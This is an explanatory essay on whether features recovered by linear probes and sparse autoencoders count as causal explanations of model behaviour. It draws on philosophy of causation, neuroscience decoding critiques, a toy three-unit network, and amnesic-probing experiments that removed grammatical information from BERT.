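# Whether Features Recovered by Probes Count as Causal Explanations of Model Behaviour

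## What it means to decode a feature and to explain a behaviour causally

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of this work involves looking for human concepts in the network's internal activity, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is true. Researchers who find a concept there often use it to explain the network's behaviour. Whether such an explanation is causal depends on what the network does with the information and on what one counts as a causal explanation.

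For example, a language model might be asked whether the statement "Lyon is in Spain" is true or false, and answer "False". A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, also returns "false" for this statement. The model may have answered "False" because it internally marked the statement as false. But the information the probe detected may also have been only a by-product, with the model producing its answer in some other way.

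### How probes and sparse autoencoders find features

A neural network computes in layers. The input enters as a list of numbers, each layer transforms the numbers from the layer before, and the last layer produces the output. In a language model, the output is a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The numbers an internal layer produces for a given input are its activations, and the whole series of operations from input to output is the forward computation. A layer's activations form a vector h, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A direction in that space is another vector w with the same number of entries, and the weighted sum w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … measures how far the point lies along that direction.

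Researchers look for directions because networks seem to store at least some concepts as directions. In the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish the weak hypothesis that some concepts are stored this way from the strong hypothesis that all are. They think the successes of probes support the weak hypothesis, and cite work showing that the strong one is false for some models.

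To train a linear probe for falsehood, a researcher collects statements labelled true or false, runs the network on each and records h at one chosen layer. The probe turns h into a probability:

p(false) = σ(w·h + b)

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b, but not the network's own weights, until the probability is high for the false statements and low for the true ones. The probe returns "false" whenever the score w·h exceeds the threshold −b. Suppose a layer had only two activations, h = (3, 1), and training had produced w = (0.5, −2) and b = 1. The score would be 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which is above the threshold of −1, and the probability of "false" would be about 0.62.

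A probe can only find a concept that somebody thought of and could label. It can also succeed by accident, because layers have so many dimensions that some direction may happen to separate the training examples. Probes can even fit labels that researchers assigned at random.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, small network with two parts. The encoder φ turns h into a long list of numbers, the code, most of which are zero. The decoder ψ then rebuilds h from the code as a sum of directions, each multiplied by its number in the code. These directions form the SAE's dictionary, and there can be far more of them than the layer has dimensions. That is the attraction of the method for researchers who suspect that networks pack more concepts into a layer than it has dimensions. Training minimises, on average over many inputs,

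‖h − ψ(φ(h))‖² + λ‖φ(h)‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The other term adds up the sizes of the numbers in the code, which penalises the SAE for each direction it uses, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Someone names a direction "refusal" or "Golden Gate Bridge" only after training, by looking at the texts on which it is active.

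This objective does not take into account what the network does next with h. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, that quite different dictionaries can do about equally well on it, so a low value does not identify a unique set of concepts. The reconstruction can also lose a good deal. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million directions, the model's performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

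Neither tool belongs to the forward computation. The model will still answer "False" if the probe is deleted, so the probe's output is not a cause of the answer. At best, both are effects of the same activations. A more plausible cause is a fact about the model itself, that h lies far along w on this input. Later layers may respond to that, in which case the network uses the direction the researcher found. Or a shift along w may make no difference to anything downstream. The probe could be accurate in either case. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare the second possibility to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but this is no evidence that the pond represents the word.

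### Four accounts of causal explanation

Philosophers have given several accounts of causal explanation, which differ on what is required for the position of h along w to causally explain the answer.

In the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives his conditions on an intervention: it must take over control of X from X's usual causes, affect Y only through X, not stem from something that affects Y by another route, and leave Y's other causes alone. For example, a falling barometer goes with storms because low pressure produces both. Moving the needle by hand breaks its link to the pressure and doesn't change the weather. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X rather than observing it. In this notation, P(storm | do(needle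 low)) equals P(storm), although P(storm | needle low) does not.

On this account, explaining Y means giving a relationship that also answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* uses the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. The pills do not explain why, since he would not have got pregnant without them. For the model, the question is whether shifting h along w, while changing nothing else that bears on the answer, would turn "False" into "True". Changing nothing else is hard in practice, since a vector that an experimenter adds to the activations may carry several concepts at once.

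The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, requires much less. He argues that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, the whole branching structure of events on which it depends. The history of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and, further back, the driver's upbringing. One can give information about this history by naming a cause, describing the history abstractly, or saying what it does not contain. Even a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" gives a little information, since this rules out, for instance, that opium is inert and its sellers secretly give customers a real sedative.

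Lewis analyses the links in that structure as counterfactual dependence, though he did not want his view of explanation to rest on this analysis. An event e causally depends on an event c if e would not have happened without c. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) adds two restrictions that matter for decoded features. First, the events must be distinct. Writing "Larry" requires writing "rr", but writing "rr" does not cause the writing of "Larry". Similarly, the individual activations fix the score w·h, so the score is a property derived from them rather than a further event that they cause. Second, we may not reason backwards from an effect to its cause and then forwards to another effect. This rules out arguing that if the probe had returned "true", the activations would have been different, and so the answer would have been too.

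Causation does not require dependence either. Suppose one assassin takes aim and fires, while a second stands ready to fire if the first does not. The first assassin's taking aim causes the victim's death, but the death does not depend on it, because the second assassin would have fired instead. Lewis counts it as a cause because a chain of events connects it to the death, each depending on the one before. Similarly, one component of a network may be able to produce the same output when an experimenter disables another, so a null result from disabling a component is weaker evidence against its causal role than it looks.

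A mechanistic explanation requires more detail. It explains a phenomenon by the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. A drug trial can show that a drug cures patients without showing how. Philosophers disagree about how much detail is enough, and some hold that leaving detail out can improve an explanation. For "Lyon is in Spain", a mechanistic explanation would trace how earlier layers produce the position along w, which later components respond to it, and how they raise the probability of "False". A probe supplies at most one candidate part and an SAE supplies thousands, but Sharkey and colleagues note that an SAE's directions describe the activations that pass through the network's mechanisms, not the mechanisms themselves.

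### Three claims about a decoded feature

People who say that the model answered "False" because of its internal "false" feature may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

- The feature is a cause. The answer came about in virtue of h lying far along w. Philosophers call such a property causally efficacious.
- The feature is causally relevant. It belongs in a causal explanation of the answer, whether or not it is efficacious itself.
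- Citing the feature gives causal information. Someone who hears it learns something about how the answer came about.

The distinction between efficacy and relevance may seem too fine to matter, and interventionists have little use for it. It arises because the score is a derived property, a weighted sum of the individual numbers in h. The later layers operate on those numbers, and one may doubt that their sum has any effect of its own. Defenders of what philosophers call program explanation reply that a property can belong in a causal explanation without having such an effect.

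Lewis discusses a similar puzzle about dispositions. Walt is immune to smallpox because he has antibodies, while Milt is immune because he has dormant cells that would make them. Suppose "immunity" names the property they share, that of having something or other that protects them. Lewis thinks this property is too disjunctive and too dependent on outside matters to cause anything. If so, an immunity never causes anyone to stay healthy. But, as with the dormitive virtue, a listener still learns something from hearing that Walt stayed healthy because he was immune. The explanation rules out, for example, that he had no protection and never met the virus.

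Causal information is even easier to give, since the thing cited need not be part of the causal history. In his earlier article *Causation*, Lewis describes an epiphenomenon as "a more or less inefficacious effect of some genuine cause". The barometer reading is an epiphenomenon with respect to the storm. But "the barometer fell" tells a listener who knows how barometers work that the pressure dropped, and that drop is part of the storm's history. A probe can be informative in the same way. Its output indicates that the layers up to that point processed "Lyon is in Spain" differently from true statements, and those layers are part of the history of the answer. The difference may still not have influenced the answer. Almost any accurate probe would pass Lewis's test on these terms, so passing it shows very little. Lewis himself says that not all explanatory information is equally valuable.

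### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into a ladder of three rungs, where evidence from a lower rung is not enough by itself to answer a question on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to refusal, meaning a model declining a harmful request. In the table, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with such a request.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
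|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer. | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it. |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is the one mechanism of refusal, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks. |
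| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have led to refusal? | On that run, the change would have produced a refusal. | The same change would work on other prompts. |

Association means that p(y | h) differs from p(y), where h is the model's activations and y is its behaviour. Intervention compares p(y) with p(y | do(h := h′)), the behaviour after an experimenter sets the activations to h′. A counterfactual starts from a particular prompt, its activations h and the model's actual response, and describes what the response would have been if the activations had been h′ instead.

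The truth probe is on the lowest rung, and in one respect it is weaker than the refusal example, because its labels describe the statements rather than the model's answers. A competent model mostly answers correctly, so anything in the activations that correlates with falsehood will also correlate with the answer "False", whether or not the answer depends on it.

Many explanations of single outputs belong on the top, counterfactual rung of the causal ladder, because they concern why the model gave a particular answer on a particular run. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the standard method with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher infers the hidden factors from the actual run, replaces the activations at layer 5 with those from "The Colosseum is in", and computes the new output with the hidden factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary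 experiments of this kind only replace the activations and lack the causal model that the other steps need, so most counterfactual claims in the field are actually interventional.

This seems too strict for the activations themselves. An experimenter who has the network's weights, the prompt and the random seed has no hidden factors left to infer, and rerunning the network with the replacement gives the counterfactual output. The objection has more force for concepts. "If the model had taken the statement to be true, it would have answered 'True'" is a claim about an interpretation of the activations, and there may be many ways of changing h that count as making the model take the statement to be true, which need not all lead to the same answer.

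Papers do not always distinguish between the rungs. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. This count depends on which rung they assign to verbs such as "encodes", and they acknowledge that some authors may use these verbs by convention, without intending the stronger claim. The count is therefore better taken as a measure of ambiguous wording than of error.

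### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" can mean something in the network, such as a direction in activation space, or what that direction stands for, such as falsehood. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the distinction that philosophers of mind draw between a representation's vehicle, the internal state that represents something, and its content, what that state represents. In the running example, the vehicle would be h lying far along w, and the content would be that the statement is false.

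Experimenters can only intervene on vehicles. If shifting h along w flips the answer, that is good evidence that the vehicle is a cause of the answer, but it doesn't establish the vehicle's content. The same direction might represent "this is false", "most people would deny this" or "the right reply here is the word 'False'". In a list of simple geographical statements, all three would apply to the same statements, so a probe trained on that list would be equally accurate whichever one the direction represented. The claim that the model answered as it did because it represented the statement as false therefore needs evidence both that the vehicle caused the answer and that it has that content.

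Millière and Buckner list three conditions that mainstream theories place on representation. The activation pattern must carry information about the feature, it must influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and it must be possible for the model to misrepresent the feature. Ordinary probing tests only the first. The third makes the model's mistakes especially useful as evidence. Suppose the model answers "True" to a false statement. If h lies on the "true" side, and moving it to the "false" side corrects the answer, that is some evidence that the model misrepresented the statement. If h already lies on the "false" side, the probe classifies the statement correctly even though the model's answer is wrong, which counts against explaining the model's answers by that feature.

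## Readable but unused information: a three-unit network and brain scans

Researchers need experiments to find out whether later layers of a large network respond to the information a probe recovers, but in a very small network anyone can check by reading the weights. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three internal units, in which a probe perfectly recovers information that never affects the output. Neuroscientists face a similar problem with brain scans, and philosophers have argued for some years about what it shows when information can be decoded from a brain.

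### A sum that the network computes and ignores

The network takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9, called i, j and k, and outputs their total. Between input and output it has three units. The pair unit computes i + j, the total unit computes i + j + k, and the copy unit repeats k. The output is a weighted sum of the units:

output = 0 × pair unit + 1 × total unit + 0 × copy unit

On the input (2, 3, 4), the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can easily recover i + j from the pair unit, which holds that sum on every input, but the network multiplies the unit's value by zero.

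Someone who saw only the probe results might guess that the network adds i and j first and then adds k, because the pair unit holds i + j and the copy unit holds k. Geiger and colleagues test guesses like this with an interchange intervention, which replaces part of a network's activation on one input with the value it takes on another input. On (2, 6, 4), the pair unit holds 8. If the network got its output by adding the pair unit to the copy unit, putting this 8 into the run on (2, 3, 4) would change the output to 8 + 4 = 12, but the output stays at 9.

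| Run | Pair unit | Total unit | Copy unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (2, 3, 4) | 5 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Input (2, 3, 4), pair unit set to 8 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Input (2, 6, 4) | 8 | 12 | 4 | 12 |

The pair unit holds 8 in both of the lower rows, but the output rises to 12 only when the input changes. An observer who never intervened would miss this, because the pair unit and the output have a correlation of about 0.82 if i, j and k vary independently and every digit is equally likely. The output averages 13.5 over all inputs and 4.5 over those where the pair unit holds 0, but intervening to set the pair unit to 0 leaves the average at 13.5.

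### Properties of the input and states of the model

"The output was 9 because i + j was 5 and k was 4" is a good explanation if it is a claim about the input. With k fixed at 4, raising i + j by 3 raises the output by 3, whether the increase comes from i or j. The statement is false if it is a claim about the pair unit and the copy unit.

The sum j + k also affects the output. With i fixed at 2, raising j + k from 7 to 10 raises the output from 9 to 12. But no unit encodes j + k, and no probe could recover it even from all three units together, because the inputs (2, 3, 4) and (3, 2, 4) produce the same values in the units, although j + k is 7 for the first and 6 for the second. A unit does encode i + j, but that unit does nothing. Whether a probe can find a property of the input inside the network therefore does not determine whether that property explains the output.

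The same ambiguity affects the "Lyon is in Spain" example. The explanation "The model answered 'False' because the statement is false" is about a relation between the input and the world. A researcher can test it without a probe, by changing the statement to "Lyon is in France" and to many others like it. The explanation "The model answered 'False' because its activations marked the statement as false" is about a state of the model. Evidence for the first explanation doesn't establish the second, because the model might respond to falsehood without using the state the probe reads.

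### The barometer and the idle unit

The pair unit correlates with the output without causing it, as a barometer reading correlates with a storm. Their common cause is i and j, which set the pair unit and separately contribute to the total unit, which sets the output. When i and j are fixed, the correlation disappears. For example, the pair unit holds 5 for every input that begins with (2, 3), so it doesn't help predict the output among those inputs.

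On Woodward's account, the pair unit does not cause the output, because no intervention on it would change the output. This holds whatever the other units contain, so no backup could be masking an effect of the unit.

On Lewis's analysis of causation, the pair unit also does not cause the output. If the pair unit had held 8, the output would still have been 9, and nothing else in the network depends on the pair unit either. Lewis's analysis excludes backwards reasoning, such as arguing that if the pair unit had held 8, then j would have been 6 and the output 12.

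His account of explanation is more lenient. Like the barometer reading, "the pair unit held 5" gives a listener who knows the wiring a fact about the causal history, namely that i + j was 5. If that counts as an explanation, the account seems too generous. A slip of paper next to the computer with "i + j = 5" written on it would be just as informative, but nobody would say that the network output 9 because of the slip.

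A defender of Lewis could reply that an explanation has to be about the causal history, and that the pair unit's value is only evidence about that history. On this stricter reading, "i + j was 5" explains the output and "the pair unit held 5" does not. The stricter reading also seems better in practice. Someone who hears that the output was 9 because the pair unit held 5 will wrongly expect that changing the pair unit would change the output.

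Geiger and colleagues chose these weights by hand, so the example shows only that a network can contain information it doesn't use. They also looked for unused information in a version of the early language model BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". Probes could recover the logical relation between the sentences' object phrases from nearly every location they tested in the model. Subtracting the probes' accuracy on randomly assigned labels did not meaningfully change this result.

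For the interchange interventions, they swapped activations at each location between every ordered pair of 1,000 examples. The swaps often changed the model's answer in the way that a logical algorithm for the task predicted, but only at a few locations. A location could fail this test and still contribute, for instance if the model reads the relation from several positions at once. Even so, the two maps differ greatly.

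A strong signal isn't a reliable sign of importance either. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Representation biases* that trained networks may represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complex ones, so a feature may be easy to find mainly because it is simple.

### The decoder's dictum

Functional MRI measures blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. In a typical decoding study, people in the scanner look at two kinds of stimulus, such as stripes with different tilts. The researchers train a classifier, usually linear, to predict from the pattern across voxels which kind a person was seeing, and test it on scans held back from training. The classifier is in effect a linear probe that reads voxels instead of activations.

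Researchers often go on to say that the brain region represents the tilt. This step relies on what Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the decoder's dictum, the principle that being able to decode information from patterns of neural activity is "strong evidence about what information those patterns represent". They argue that the dictum is false.

As Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct it, the case for the dictum depends on a similarity between the classifier and the brain. If a region represents something, other parts of the brain must be able to read it, and many neuroscientists think that neurons do this by taking something like a weighted sum of the activity they receive. A linear classifier also takes a weighted sum, so the brain could presumably extract whatever the classifier can. Neuroscientists distrust non-linear classifiers because a powerful enough one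 can recover information that the brain could not exploit. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers also exploit any difference between the conditions that improves their accuracy, and that nothing in their training favours the differences that the brain uses.

Their best evidence comes from the visual system, where other methods have shown what many regions do. The primary visual cortex, V1, represents the tilt of lines in columns of cells, and classifiers can decode tilt from it. But voxels are too coarse to resolve the columns, and researchers disagree about what the classifiers detect. It could be small imbalances in how the voxels sample the columns, a bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the stimulus. So even when a region represents the decoded property, the classifier may be relying on a different signal that varies with it.

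Decoding accuracy can also mislead researchers about which brain region matters. Most cells in the visual area MT encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. Yet one study that Ritchie and colleagues cite decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT. Failure to decode information also doesn't show that a region lacks it. In macaques, recordings from single neurons show that certain regions strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, but classifiers could not recover this from fMRI data.

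More elaborate decoding tests can also give wrong results. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* describes one that checks whether a region encodes a stimulus's position in the same way regardless of its orientation. The test gave strong evidence that V1 does this, which is incorrect.

Some of these problems come from measurement and don't arise in artificial networks, where researchers can record every activation exactly. But the pair unit shows that even exact measurements don't establish whether the network uses the information.

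### Linking decoding to behaviour

One remedy is to check whether the decoded information predicts what people do. In an experiment where people had to tell shapes apart, classifiers could decode each shape's category from early visual areas and from a later area, the lateral occipital complex. But in the later area they succeeded only on trials where people answered correctly, which suggests that people's answers drew on the information there. Ritchie and colleagues consider this evidence useful but insufficient, because the brain may never use a region's information even if it correlates with information the brain does use.

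Ritchie and colleagues propose a tighter link between brain activity and behaviour, in which a psychological model predicts behaviour from the geometry of the activity patterns. People tend to respond more slowly to stimuli near the border between two categories. The model predicts that brain patterns near the classifier's boundary will go with slow responses and patterns far from it with fast ones, and studies have found this relationship. Ritchie and colleagues think this finding makes it implausible that the information is present only in a format the brain can't use, though they do not claim that such results settle what the patterns represent.

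Their other example uses representational similarity analysis to compare the distances between brain patterns with people's judgements of how similar the stimuli are. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues note in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that this method has led to contradictory findings, particularly when researchers compare primate vision with deep neural networks.

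The proposal improves on the dictum, but a brain region that has no effect on behaviour could still pass the test. Suppose one region drives people's responses and also sends a faithful copy of its activity to a second region, which affects nothing. Distances in the second region's activity would predict response times as well as distances in the first region's activity.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, describe a similar region. In their example, a person decides whether to eat an apple based on neural activity that represents its ripeness. Some of that activity spills over into an area with no role in the decision. The area carries information about both the ripeness and the decision, but it isn't what they call functional, because nothing downstream uses that information.

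Their other measures concern only information. Sensitivity, I(s;r)/H(s), is the share of the uncertainty about s that r removes, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is the information the two variables share. Specificity, I(s;r)/H(r), is the share of the variation in r that s accounts for. Invariance means that r does not depend on other features when s is fixed. The pair unit scores the maximum of 1 on both sensitivity and specificity for i + j, and it does not vary with k when i + j is fixed. It is therefore an ideal representation of i + j by these measures, but it is not functional at all.

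Pohl and colleagues argue that "use implies causality" and that the strongest evidence comes from intervening on neural activity while leaving the stimulus and task unchanged. They cite an experiment in which stimulating MT neurons that prefer a particular direction of motion biased animals' reports towards that direction. This shows that MT activity influences the reports, which no level of decoding accuracy could show.

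### Which category, and in what code?

Even if a region's activity affects behaviour, a classifier may give the wrong idea of what that activity represents. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard make four further objections to inferring representations from decoding.

They imagine a neuroscientist who trains a classifier to distinguish brain responses to living and non-living things, and dies before publishing. A colleague finds the pictures and scans without the labels. By coincidence, all the living things are small and all the non-living things are large, so the colleague trains a classifier for size. The new classifier works just as well on the same patterns. A better set of pictures could separate life from size, but some other category might still fit the data equally well.

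This makes it hard to tell when a brain has misrepresented something. Suppose the pattern for a cow falls among those for non-living things. If the patterns represent life, the brain has misrepresented the cow. If they represent size, there may be no mistake, because cows are large. Gessell and colleagues doubt that studying people's errors will solve the problem, partly because people also err when they are tired or press the wrong button. This is less of a worry for artificial networks, since researchers can rerun a network on the same input and inspect every step.

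They also point out that a classifier learns only what separates its categories. One that distinguishes cats from dogs may give equally uncertain results for a rabbit, which resembles both, and a teddy bear, which resembles neither. A truth probe has the same limitation, so it would still return some probability of falsehood for the question "Where is Lyon?"

Their last objection concerns null results. A classifier may fail because the researchers chose unsuitable stimuli or the wrong type of classifier, or because a typical voxel averages over about 630,000 neurons. Only the voxel problem goes away in an artificial network. Gessell and colleagues conclude that robust evidence of representation will probably require interventions and better theory about what the neurons are doing.

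A classifier can also succeed with features that are not part of the brain's code. Popov, Ostarek and Tenison (2018) support this with three simulations in *Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural representations*. An earlier version of the paper, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations*, uses binary numbers to stand in for brain activity. Each number from 0 to 99,999 has 17 binary digits, which represent voxels, and five decimal digits, which represent the features that a researcher believes the brain encodes. The simulation fits linear regressions on 90% of the numbers to predict each binary digit from the decimal digits. It then compares the predicted pattern for each remaining number with the actual patterns of all the remaining numbers. On average, the correct pattern ranked at about the 70th percentile for similarity, where guessing would give the 50th.

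This works because the two codes are systematically related. For example, every number from 65,536 upwards starts with a 1 in 17-digit binary, so every five-digit decimal number that starts with 7, 8 or 9 does too. But nothing in the binary code stands for a decimal digit. The researcher is arguably wrong only about the format, since the binary pattern does represent the number. The format matters for a causal explanation, however, because later steps operate on binary digits and an attempt to change "the decimal digit" would have no single target.

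### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding turns three conditions on representation into tests for language models. The conditions are information, use and misrepresentation, and they are much like those that Millière and Buckner list. Harding regards the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, since philosophers disagree about the details.

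A probe tests for information. If Z is the property and h the activations, the information they share is

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

where H(Z|h) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once h is known. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than H(Z|h), so a low loss guarantees that there is information. If half of a set of statements are false, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that h carries at least 0.8 bits about falsehood. Harding requires the probe to succeed on inputs outside its training set.

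Testing for use takes an ablation, an intervention that removes or reduces the information. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers read the property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The ablation a must make every accurate probe g that is a plausible stand-in less certain:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

It must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. If the model's output then gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the information. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If the model was using information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two closer to 50% each. A switch to "was" 99% of the time would not count as evidence of this, even if the model performed worse.

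The test for misrepresentation is again whether correcting the activations improves the output. Harding's example is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, shifting the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. An interchange intervention is less suited to this because it copies activations from another sentence, and researchers would first have to know that the model represented that sentence correctly.

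The pair unit meets the information criterion but fails the use criterion, because changing its value never makes the output worse. For the same reason, correcting it could not improve the output.

The criteria are harder to apply to all three units together, because i + j is also the difference between the total unit and the copy unit. A thorough ablation would have to disrupt that difference too. But Harding's condition on other properties requires k and i + j + k to stay readable, and subtracting one from the other gives i + j, so no intervention can satisfy both demands.

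Harding accepts that real experiments can only approximate these conditions, and suggests controlling for the properties that appear in rival explanations of the behaviour. Choosing the probes is also an open problem. If the later layers read a property in a way that none of the probes does, an ablation may leave intact the information the model uses, making a used feature look unused. If no intervention can change one property without changing another, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of the two the activations represent.

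## Removing grammatical information from BERT

To meet Harding's use criterion, a researcher has to remove information from a model and check whether its output gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the first widely used test of this kind in *Amnesic Probing*. They applied it to BERT, a model trained mainly to fill in hidden words, to see whether the grammatical information that probes find in BERT helps it predict words.

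The experiments covered six properties of the words in a sentence. Two are part-of-speech labels, one from a coarse set of 12 and the other from a fine set of 45. The 41 dependency labels give a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. Named-entity labels mark names of people, places and so on. The last two properties are whether a word begins a phrase and whether it ends one.

### Iterative nullspace projection

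Elazar and colleagues removed each property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) had introduced the method to strip protected attributes such as gender from a model's activations. INLP has four steps.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations h.
2. Take the probe's direction w, and subtract from every activation the part that lies along it.
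3. Train a new probe on the altered activations, and remove its direction too.
4. Continue until the newest probe does hardly better than always guessing the commonest label. Elazar and colleagues stopped within one percentage point of that baseline.

The subtraction in step 2 is

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

For the two-activation falsehood probe described earlier, h was (3, 1) and w was (0.5, −2), so w·h is −0.5 and ‖w‖² is 4.25. The new activation h′ is about (3.06, 0.76), and its score w·h′ is 0. Every other new activation also has a score of 0, so the probe gives every statement the same probability of being "false". The nullspace in the method's name is the set of points where the score is 0.

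One round of removal is seldom enough, because several directions may each partly predict the property. If a property has many labels, its probe has one direction per label, so each round can remove many directions. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions. Removing coarse part of speech took 22 rounds and eliminated 264 directions. Removing dependency labels took 18 rounds and eliminated 738, which left very little of the activations.

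### What happened to BERT's predictions

Elazar and colleagues began with BERT's last layer, whose activations go straight to the step that scores possible words. In this experiment the input included the word BERT had to predict, so BERT's initial accuracy was 94%.

Any damage to the activations might make predictions worse, so "Amnesic Probing" includes two controls. The first removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. The second gives the damaged model the correct labels for the removed property as extra input and retrains its final step. If predictions got worse because the property was missing, they should then recover.

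| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | With labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
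| Phrase start | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Phrase end | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Probes recover phrase boundaries far more often than chance, yet removing this information made BERT's predictions very slightly better. The clearest positive result came from removing coarse part of speech, which led to a loss of 32 points, compared with 4 when random directions were removed. The large loss from removing dependency information is much less informative than it looks, because removing random directions did nearly as much harm.

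Elazar and colleagues concluded that how accurately a probe recovered a property did not track the property's importance to the task. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between the two was close to zero (p = 0.871). But six properties are a very small sample, and the raw accuracies are hard to compare. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy, although always guessing the most common label would do nearly as well. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beats that guess raises the correlation with the loss in word accuracy to about 0.77. The phrase-boundary results therefore support the conclusion better than the correlation does.

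BERT makes some use even of phrase boundaries. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, as in its training, removing information about phrase starts and phrase ends lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. Perhaps phrase boundaries add little when the word itself is in the input.

The types of mistake BERT made are also evidence, because Harding's criterion requires the output to get worse in the expected way. With the word hidden, removing coarse part of speech cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, while random removal left accuracy on determiners intact. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final", which are mistakes one would expect from a model that had lost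 information about part of speech.

The effect also depended on the layer. With the word visible, probes could predict coarse part of speech from every layer with over 80% accuracy, but removing this information reduced BERT's accuracy most at layer 11 of 12, by 41 points. When the researchers removed it from one of the first seven layers, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points. Either INLP had left information that a linear probe could not detect, or later layers reconstructed the part of speech from what remained.

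### Removing too much or too little

INLP relies on the assumption that a probe's direction encodes only the target property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) cast doubt on this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Even when they made conditions as favourable as possible for a probe to learn only the property, the trained probe gave some weight to other features. In English, for example, a verb's subject and the noun nearest the verb usually match in number. A probe for the subject's number will probably rely a little on the nearest noun, so removing the probe's direction damages information about both. If BERT then chooses the wrong verb, either loss could be responsible.

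Restoring the labels only partly addresses this worry. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model may use the labels to make up for the loss of other information.

Later work suggests that most of the damage in the original experiment came from removing information other than the target attribute. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that most of INLP's effects came after linear classifiers could no longer recover the attribute. It proposes mean projection, which uses the differences between the average activations for each label to remove one direction per label in a single step. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran three of the six tests with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. The table gives word accuracy after each removal, with the result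 for removing random directions in brackets. Accuracy before removal was again 94%.

| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

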